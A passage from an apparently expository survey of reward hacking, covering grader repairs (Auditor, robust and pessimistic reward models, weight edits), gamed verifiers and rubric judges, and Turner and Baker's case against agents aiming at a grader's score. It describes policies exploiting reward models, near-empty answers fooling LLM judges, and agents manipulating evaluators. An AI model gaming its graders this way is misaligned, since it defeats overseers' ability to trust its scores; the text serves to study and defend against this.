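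Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to biases in the shared training data. If raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to reward agreement. Comparing models can miss such a bias, just as it can miss the misleading patterns in the image experiments.

Adv-RM's attacks on one of the two Nemotron reward models did not work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. These results are little evidence that reward models seldom share errors, because the attacker was rewarded for finding responses on which two models disagree and so was unlikely to find shared errors.

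### Other ways to repair a grader

Beigi and colleagues' method, also called *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a detector called the Auditor. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations just before they become a score and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. A second policy, the Hacker, trains to get high scores from the reward model without being detected by the Auditor. Each improves by training against the other.

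The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. Beigi and colleagues therefore rate the suspiciousness of each response as

S = (1 − C) · G.

Here G measures how far the score of the Hacker's response exceeds that of the response people preferred, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares the direction from the rejected to the preferred response with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, both in the reward model's internal space, and is 1 if they are the same. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G is 2. With C at 0.1, S is 1.8, and the Hacker's response looks suspicious because it scores very high for reasons unlike the usual ones. With C at 0.9, S is only 0.2.

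When the actual policy trains, it receives

r(y) · A(y)^γ,

where A(y) is the Auditor's estimate and γ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model. The average score was 0.91 for the genuine ones and 0.89 for the exploits, so the score alone was nearly useless for telling them apart. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, a response at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and a response at the second keeps 4%.

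The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B included Adv-RM and a version that retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's responses, without an Auditor. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
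| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Retraining on known exploits removed a little under half of the increase in code gaming, which is a modest result for a view that compares exploits to bugs. The Auditor removed almost three quarters. Beigi and colleagues suggest that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training. However, the Auditor stays frozen while the policy trains, so the reward model and the Auditor together are still a fixed learned grader, and a policy could learn to produce responses that satisfy both.

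The Auditor also detected some exploits it hadn't been trained on much better than others. When trained on either sycophancy or needlessly long answers, it scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when trained on either of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse. A new type of exploit could therefore go undetected.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, changed how the reward model learns. They trained reward models together with search-engine components that also score texts, because all of these fail in the same testable way: a worse text outscores a better one. During training, their program alters a response, for instance by scrambling some letters, swapping words or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Such a change should never raise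 the score, so training adds the penalty

w · max(0, r(altered) − r(original))².

If the alteration raises the score from 1 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25w, and there is no penalty if it lowers the score. Another part of the training perturbs the numbers that represent each word inside the network.

They tested reward models with 3 billion parameters on 100 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones. The attacker edited a bad response until it outscored the good one, trying 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. Simple edits to letters and words succeeded 93.3% of the time against an ordinary reward model, taking 98 steps on average. Against a model trained on all the alterations together, they succeeded 62.7% of the time and took 276 steps. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good response raised its score in 2.33% of cases with the ordinary model and 0.03% with the model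 trained on alterations. Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

The policies benefited less. A language model compared answers from policies trained against the robust and the ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward models. At the lower of two KL penalties, it preferred answers from the policy trained against the robust model in 46.3% of comparisons and from the other policy in 42.6%, and the rest were ties. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on the judgments of another learned grader.

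All these methods need examples of what a bad response looks like. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid this by making the reward model distrust its own favourites. In each round, the starting policy writes 64 responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then reduces

(average score of the favourites − average score of reference responses) + β · prediction loss,

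where the prediction loss is the standard loss on people's recorded choices. If the recorded choices support a high score, lowering it makes the predictions worse, so the score tends to stay high. A high score that no recorded choice supports can fall at little cost.

Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries written by a 1-billion-parameter model. A larger language model compared them with summaries written by people. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 7.2% of the comparisons, and one trained on the pessimistic reward model won 40.8%. This is a large gain in robustness, but the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so the summaries were hardly better than those of the standard recipe. Xu and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, the outputs a pessimistic reward model rates highest will be nearly as good as those any competing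 reward model rates highest. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that the data cover the competitor's highest-rated outputs, but adversarial counterexamples are usually outputs that the data do not cover.

The easiest repair changes only the last step of the reward calculation. Most reward models turn a response into a long list of numbers h and compute the score as a weighted sum, r = w·h. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of good and flawed legal and policy answers in which the reward model scored the flawed one higher. For each type of flaw, they averaged the difference in h between the two answers. This average is a direction that the reward model mistakenly rewards, and they removed it from w.

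In two dimensions, suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the average difference lies along the first dimension. A flawed answer whose h differs from the good answer's by (2, −1) scores 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2 points higher. Removing the first dimension changes the weights to (0, 4) without further training of the network, and the flawed answer then scores 4 points lower. In practice, Liu and colleagues subtracted between 1.1 and 2.5 times the mistaken component, so that moving in that direction lowered an answer's score. A policy might in principle exploit this too, by moving as far as possible in the opposite direction.

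Liu and colleagues edited eight reward models and tested them on held-out pairs. On the types of flaw the edits targeted, the models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often on average, according to the paper's summary, although the detailed results average 24.0 points. One 3-billion-parameter model improved from 46.5% to 82.9%, while fine-tuning it on similar examples reached only 54.3%. On the flaws the edits did not target, all eight models improved according to the text, but the detailed results show small declines in three. No policy was trained against the edited models, and the test pairs were fixed in advance, so the results do not show how the models would perform against a policy that searches for new flaws.

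### Robustness against one search

The main objection to this view is that training may fix only the errors that a particular search finds. For example, a reward model could learn to reject text without punctuation and still be easy to fool in other ways. When Adv-RM's attack fails after two rounds, the reward model may have no serious errors left, or it may have errors that a policy with the same starting point and the same second reward model does not find. Bukharin and colleagues report that adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, and they suspect that the attacks were too similar to one another.

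The experiments of Tamber and colleagues directly support the objection. One of their attacks, which they left out of the combined training, used a language model to suggest plausible replacement words. It succeeded 99.3% of the time against the ordinary reward model and 97.0% against the robust one. In counting successes, they assumed that the edited response was still worse than the good one. That assumption is safe for scrambled letters but less certain after dozens of sensible word changes, so some of these successes may be real improvements to the text. Even so, the results differ sharply from those for the attacks used in training.

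A defender of the view can point out that some of the protection carried over to the unfamiliar attack, which needed 83 steps on average against the robust model, compared with 49 before. As in software security, a defence that makes attacks harder is useful even if it doesn't stop them all. Adv-RM also retrains its attacker in every round, so the repaired reward model has withstood a search directed at it and not merely a list of old counterexamples.

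A better reply is that a reward model only has to withstand ordinary training, which may be a much weaker search. The overtrained policy met the strict criterion on 1.34% of prompts, while Adv-RM's attacker met it on all of them. A reward model that survives the stronger search therefore has a margin of safety against the weaker one. I find this persuasive for policies like those in the experiment, which had 8 billion parameters and trained for 150 steps, but less so for a more capable policy that trains much longer. Adv-RM's search can also miss errors that both models share, because it rewards only responses that the second model scores poorly. An ordinary policy can still exploit those errors.

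Developers could keep repairing the grader during training by searching the policy's latest outputs for errors. This would answer the objection that a frozen grader cannot respond to changes in the policy, but a person or another model would still have to recognise the new errors. Any errors that a second reward model misses would remain in the repaired grader, while human reviewers are limited by what they can detect and how much they can read.

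A fair test would freeze the repaired grader, then give it to people who know how the repair works and want to break it. They should be free to use a type of search that the repair did not use. Tamber and colleagues found that reward models could look misleadingly robust when the attacker had fewer attempts, so the results should show how the attackers' success grows with the number of attempts, for both the repaired and the ordinary grader.

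The test should also train a policy against the repaired grader well past the point where an unrepaired grader fails, preferably starting from a more capable model than the one used for the repair. Xu and colleagues came closest to this when they removed the KL penalty and let the policy drift. People who had no part in the repair should then judge the outputs, including some that are excellent but unusual. Adv-RM marks a response as rejected because a second model scores it low, so it could teach a grader to reject good responses unlike those either model was trained on. None of these five methods has yet passed a test that meets all these conditions.

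## The view that the concept can be split into checkable criteria

Developers can also split a broad concept into narrow criteria instead of using one grader for all of it. A single score for "a good medical answer" combines accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, and nobody can tell from the score which of these the grader misjudged. A narrower question, such as whether the answer gives the maximum daily dose, is easier to settle and to audit. Supporters of this view use a program to check the criteria that have exact answers and a judge to check the rest against a written list.

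### Exact checks

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a known solution, or runs code against tests. The reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. The checks need little compute and no human labels, and developers have widely assumed that they are hard to game.

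A program that compares two numbers has no learned concept for a policy to exploit. It errs mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the solution has "1/2". On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one such program produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language model doing the same job produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

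Random mistakes of either kind do limited damage. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, whatever the answers contain. Correct answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. With the figures above, this advantage is 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the language model. Training still favours correct answers as long as the advantage is positive, but more slowly. In one experiment in the survey, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, so this tolerance varies.

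Mistakes that depend on the content of an answer are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic task where a planted error rewarded wrong answers containing "python", the policy's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error.

Exact checks can also accept bad work when they test less than the developer wants. In another surveyed study, an attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may have lost the original problem's meaning in translation.

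In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker correctly tested whether the output gave every example the right label, but it did not test whether the output stated a general rule. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, listed the label of each example instead of finding a rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not do this.

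### Scoring with a rubric

Most medical questions have no single answer that a program could look up. For these, developers write a *rubric*, a separate list of criteria for each prompt, and give each criterion a weight w. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. A judge reads the response and sets g to 1 for each criterion that holds and to 0 for each that does not. In the version used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is

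R = [sum of w·g over the positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over the negative criteria] / sum of all |w|.

For example, a user who takes ibuprofen for back pain might ask what to do about a new stomach ache. The rubric could contain three criteria:

- The answer explains that ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers (weight 5).
- It tells the user to get urgent help if their stools turn black (weight 3).
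- It recommends a higher dose (weight −2).

An answer that explains the risk of ulcers, omits the warning about stools, and does not recommend a higher dose scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. With the warning, it would score 1. An empty answer scores 0.2, because it also avoids recommending a higher dose.

A developer can read these criteria, dispute them and see which ones a response failed, which a single number from a reward model doesn't allow. The formula also limits the effect of any one mistake. If the judge wrongly credits the warning about stools, the reward rises by only 0.3, whereas the robot that poured away bleach could raise its score without limit. However, a policy that gets undeserved credit on many criteria at once can still approach the maximum reward.

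There is evidence that the method improves answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical rubrics with a good judge. Its score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.316.

### The judge still needs a concept for every criterion

A criterion such as "uses clear, jargon-free language" is narrower than "a good medical answer", but no program can check it. The judge has to recognise clear language, a concept it learned from examples.

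A judge model can fail even at checking whether an answer matches a given solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to answer questions with only phrases like "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them. They then tested twelve judges on questions from five benchmarks. Each time, the judge received a question, the correct solution and one of ten near-empty answers, which included a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step."

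| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with near-empty answers added to the training data | 0.1% | 2.9% |

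The paper reports that GPT-4o has a false positive rate of up to 35% on punctuation-only answers. In the detailed results, that figure is for a blank space on school arithmetic problems, and a promise to solve the problem step by step had a higher rate, 53.6%.

Prompting the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts was not a reliable defence. On the arithmetic problems, this raised the average rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the solution and the answer, lowered the rate for the 72-billion-parameter model on those problems from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

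Zhao and colleagues used a form of adversarial training to produce the judge in the last row of the table. They took 20,000 questions, had a language model write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They then trained the judge on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. None of the ten test answers appeared among the added examples, so the resistance carried over to new phrases. The judge also agreed with people about as often as a version trained without the added examples. However, most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary examples, and ten fixed phrases are a much easier test than a policy that searches for new ones.

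Newer judges are harder to fool in this way. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted essentially one of 14 degenerate answers. Judges still make errors when they apply rubric criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on medical criteria. GPT-5 wrongly credited a criterion in 4.4% of all its verdicts, and the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini did so in 10.3%. When they compared each of the three newest models with the other two, the figure was 1.0% to 3.8%.

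Those three models appear to agree with one another more than with people, though the two kinds of agreement were measured differently. Each model matched the majority of the other two on at least 95% of criteria. Compared with medical and scientific experts' verdicts on other responses, the models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that weights passes and failures equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. Experts disagree with each other about this much too, so some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. But agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

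### Training against a weak and a strong judge

To find out how much these errors matter in training, Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same training four times, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model) in both medicine and science. A reference panel of the three newest models scored the policy's responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The strong judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority 92% of the time.

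The *exploitation rate* is measured every 25 training steps, using the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous check. It is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/12 = 25%. Requiring unanimous rejection keeps the estimate low.

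In medicine, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge, with no upward trend. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise in medicine.

A rate above zero does not prove that the policy exploited anything. A judge that makes random mistakes will also give some undeserved credits, and these are more common among new credits than among old ones it has confirmed repeatedly. The rise with the weak judge is better evidence, because random mistakes would not become more frequent as training continued.

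The weak judge's own score for the medical policy kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 at step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The later part of training with the weak judge therefore undid some, but not all, of the earlier gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs and used language models to sort them by cause. One criterion in their rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Invented answers to it can illustrate the three main kinds of failure:

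- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The answer says that plasma rises more than red cell mass but never mentions dilution. The judge credits the whole criterion for half of its content.
- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy. The judge infers that the writer knows why and credits an explanation that is not there.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that the heart pumps more blood during pregnancy. This is on the same topic, and the judge accepts it as the required claim.

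The most common type of mistake was giving credit when only one part of a two-part criterion was met, even though the judge was explicitly instructed to reject a criterion if any part was missing. The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made each type of mistake in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that better judges make the same kinds of mistakes less often, though the comparison relied on language models sorting the mistakes into a fixed set of categories.

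Another test put the rubric in the policy's prompt. The panel then gave even the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions, about twice the highest score that training achieved without the rubric in the prompt. The small model could therefore meet most of the criteria when it knew them. When it couldn't see the rubric, training had to teach it which points the rubric was likely to contain, and a weak judge could give it credit for vague approximations of those points.

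Mahmoud and colleagues turned this into a warning signal that needs no panel. They measured the probability the policy assigned to its own rubric-guided answers without the rubric in the prompt, relative to the probability it assigned with the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judges' scores kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

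### Biases planted in the judge

In those runs, the only evidence that a credit was undeserved came from other judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in the reward instead. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second looked only for a chosen irrelevant feature. The policy received

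reward = rubric score + 0.5·b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. A response that deserves 0.4 and has the feature earns 0.9, more than a response that deserves 0.8 and lacks it.

They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. They tested each in separate training runs on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, and its reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. It did not learn to produce blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the special layout in medicine, perhaps because it rarely produced them there to begin with. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, so a short trial run could have missed several of the biases.

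Training on medical questions without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the planted bias rewarded self-praise, training lowered the score to 36.1. When it rewarded particular words or blessings, training still raised the score, but only to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

A general benchmark might not have revealed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the policy trained to praise itself in instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same habits.

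The experiment shows that an irrelevant preference in the judge can dominate training even when the rubric is unchanged. This evidence is limited because the planted bonus is simpler than most natural biases, all the runs used one small policy, and the reference rubric score also came from a language model.

### What the rubric leaves out

A perfect judge would remove every error described so far, but it would still calculate the same R. Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question explains the risk of ulcers, gives the warning about stools and does not recommend a higher dose, but also claims that drinking milk cures ulcers. No criterion mentions milk, so even a perfect judge would score the answer (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.

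Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished omissions in the rubric from misjudged criteria. They found misjudged criteria by comparing the training judge's verdicts with the panel's on the same rubric, and omissions by comparing the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric.

They applied the second comparison to the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were as follows.

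| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it contains. Content criteria, such as stating a fact, listing symptoms or adding a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even if the policy had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only about 4 points out of 100, less than the 13 it gained from extra content.

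The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Answers that met more content criteria tended to be longer and to make more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was unrelated to how many content criteria an answer met. The policy therefore seems to have made more errors largely by making more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a policy on a more balanced rubric.

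The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions were to rate conciseness, count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. With other instructions, they might have valued the extra content more. No people compared the two sets of answers. The result also varied with the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that had a winner.

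Better judging reduced the total harm. In medicine, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. An improved judge cannot be expected to remove the remaining decline, because the rubric contains no grounds for deducting points for it.

Developers could rewrite the rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding negative criteria or updating the list during training. Changing only the weights would help little. Scores on the absence criteria fell by only 2.0 points while scores on the content criteria rose by 14.9, so the trained policy would keep the higher score unless content carried less than about 12% of the weight. A policy trained under different weights would behave differently, but its scores on the absence criteria would still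 barely reflect the faults that the judges noticed without a rubric.

Specific negative criteria, such as a ban on claiming that milk cures ulcers, work only for errors that somebody has foreseen. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers the rest, and some of the rubrics already included one. The panel found that the trained policy met such criteria slightly more often than the untrained model (39.1% against 36.2%), but when the same models judged without the rubric, they rated the trained policy's factual correctness lower than the untrained model's. To apply a general criterion properly, a judge has to check every claim in the answer, which requires much of the broad concept that the rubric was supposed to replace.

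## The view that an agent should not aim at a grader's score

Adversarial training and rubrics both aim to make a grader harder to fool. In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that no amount of this work would fix one common design, in which the AI system's own goal is to get a high grade. They wanted developers to build agents that aim for the result the grader was meant to measure.

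### An agent that wants a high grade

The design has two parts. An actor proposes plans, which may be long sequences of actions in the real world, and a grader estimates how good each plan is. If the developers want diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the actor looks for the plan with the highest estimate. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent whose goal is a high grade looks for any plan that gets one, including plans that get it by fooling the grader.
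2. Nobody can build a grader that withstands this search when the agent has a very large space of plans to choose from.
3. Designs that need such a grader therefore fail once the agent is capable enough.

The first premise follows from the description of the agent, but the second is a prediction. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent. His main reason is the number of possible plans. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. If the grader overrates just one of them by enough, that plan will score higher than every plan graded accurately.

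The agent also has to find that plan. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that a grader with errors can still be safe if the agent cannot exploit them. The argument is therefore strongest for agents much more capable than any that exist, and Turner and Baker stated it for the limit of an agent's development.

A correspondent pointed out to Turner that nothing can fool a grader that gives 1 to a single plan, such as sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in a specified way, and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this and limited his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves, which are the ones people would want a capable agent for. He also expected little trouble from an agent with only a few actions to choose from, but serious trouble if an action could be three paragraphs of English.

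None of this requires the agent to tamper with a camera or a computer. For example, the grading rule could be the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. The agent can't tamper with Einstein, because he is dead, but it could still search for plans that would have misled him.

### The two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the problem with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. They call the boy *value-child* in the first case and *evaluation-child* in the second.

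At first the two behave alike. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, unknowingly gives slightly better marks to plans that bring him near the teacher. He starts to work a little less and spend more time near the gym. Once he is far more intelligent than his mother, he searches his model of her judgement for weaknesses. He might discover that drawing certain strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model return a mark of 10 million, while good behaviour gets 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to use this trick, because it involves no hard work.

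Let D(p) be the number of diamonds an agent expects from plan p, and G(p) the grade it expects the plan to get. An agent that aims at the grade chooses plans for their G(p) and cares about D(p) only as a way to raise G(p), whereas an agent that values diamonds chooses plans for their D(p). If a plan has a huge G(p) but a D(p) of zero, only the agent that aims at the grade wants it.

Turner rejected the idea that G is just a slightly inaccurate version of D. He compared two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. With superhuman intelligence, both would still make diamonds. But he expected a superintelligent system that wanted high estimates of diamond production to make none.

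Many uses of graders fall outside the argument. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader, but he still wants to have fun with his brother. The argument would apply to him only if his sole aim in life were to carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. Turner and Baker added this clarification in December 2022, after readers thought they opposed any planning that involves evaluation.

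The argument also does not rule out training with a grader, and Turner and Baker explicitly accept using one to train an agent to care about diamonds. If a developer gives an agent a reward of 1 whenever it touches a diamond, the reward changes the agent's network, and the agent may come to pursue diamonds, rewards or something else. The argument therefore applies to a chatbot trained with a reward model only if the chatbot chooses its answers for the scores it predicts they will get. A chatbot that flatters users only out of habit is not aiming at a score, even if an error in the reward model caused the habit.

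### Why diamonds would be no easier than human values

To test whether the difficulty comes from the complexity of human values, Turner and Baker considered simpler goals: making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing tic-tac-toe. In each case, they expected a superintelligent agent searching over real-world plans to find one that exploits the grader. For example, the agent can deceive or manipulate a person judging whether a strawberry has moved.

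They concluded that the design adds the same great difficulty whatever the goal, and that researchers should look for one that doesn't. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

The comparison is a thought experiment, and its result has another possible explanation. Diamonds and strawberries are simple to define, but a system still has to recognise them with a learned concept. If all learned concepts have counterexamples, simple goals would be hard for that reason, and an agent that valued diamonds directly would also have a flawed concept of a diamond. The equal difficulty of the five goals counts against the complexity of human values as the main cause, but it does not establish that aiming for a high grade is the cause.

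### Repairs that Turner and Baker reject

One proposed fix is to improve the grader as the agent improves, so that the agent can never exploit it. Supporters often argue that checking a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker reply that this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the grader works and designs the plan to mislead it. They doubt that even a human-level grader could withstand a human-level agent.

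This reply is convincing for a grader that receives only the finished plan. Shah's example is an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, which is almost impossible to judge without knowing what the sequence does. He wanted the grader to also receive the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the agent's whole training history. The grader could then reject plans that make the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Turner and Baker's reply doesn't rule out such a grader, although nobody has shown how to build one that understands a superhuman agent's reasoning.

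Proponents of this view argue that giving the grader more time would not be enough. They imagine people with enhanced abilities who spend 5,000 years evaluating each plan, and argue that some plan would impair these people's thinking and make them return a huge number. Wei Dai, a commenter, answered that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan, and would return an error if he still felt unsure. Turner replied that the procedure would still have to be a perfectly robust function from plans to grades. Dai's caution would stop plans that look doubtful, but the search favours plans that fool the evaluator without raising doubts.

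A less ambitious agent could *satisfice*, or accept any plan graded above some threshold. Turner and Baker object that a plan chosen at random from those above a high threshold may still be disastrous, because plans that trick the grader can outnumber honest ones. In the example with 10^20 plans, suppose that building a second AI to persuade the grader takes 10 specific actions, while honestly earning the same grade takes 15. The remaining steps can be anything, so 10^10 plans contain the trick and only 10^5 contain the honest method. A random choice among these plans picks the trick 99.999% of the time.

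That calculation assumes every sequence of actions is equally likely. Real planners consider plans that their experience suggests, and these rarely include building a persuasive AI. Turner and Baker also concede that if the highest possible grade is 1, some good plans may get it. They expect many bad plans to get it too, but don't estimate the proportion.

Another proposal is for the agent to *quantilise*, which means taking a base distribution of plans, keeping the best-graded fraction q and choosing one of those at random. If a fraction e of the base distribution fools the grader, such plans make up at most e/q of those kept. With e at one in a million and q at 1%, the agent chooses a fooling plan at most 0.01% of the time. Turner and Baker ask where the base distribution would come from and whether any suitable q exists if all plans are equally likely.

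Their question is a strong objection to a uniform distribution, in which the tricks may far outnumber the good plans. It is weaker against a distribution of plans that people might try, where e could be very small. Even then, the agent does no better than the top 1% of what people would have tried, and the risk accumulates over many decisions. If each decision has a 0.01% chance of selecting a fooling plan, an agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of selecting at least one. Quantilising could therefore be useful for a limited number of moderately ambitious tasks, which is less than its supporters might want but more than Turner and Baker allow.

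They also reject penalising the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses. Somebody would have to read the actor's thoughts, and the actor might find inputs that fool that person. When a commenter suggested combining many different graders, Turner answered that the actor would still try to trick each of them. He considered it bad design for one part of a system to work against another, even if the defence succeeds.

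### Values that guide the search

Turner set out his alternative in a follow-up essay. It starts from a theory of motivation in which a value is an influence on decisions that is active in certain situations. He calls such an influence a *shard*. A person's liking for candy, for example, might consist of thousands of small rules. One rule might make them plan to get candy when they are hungry, their blood sugar is low and candy is within reach. Another might make their mouth water at the word "candy", though they would still like candy without that rule.

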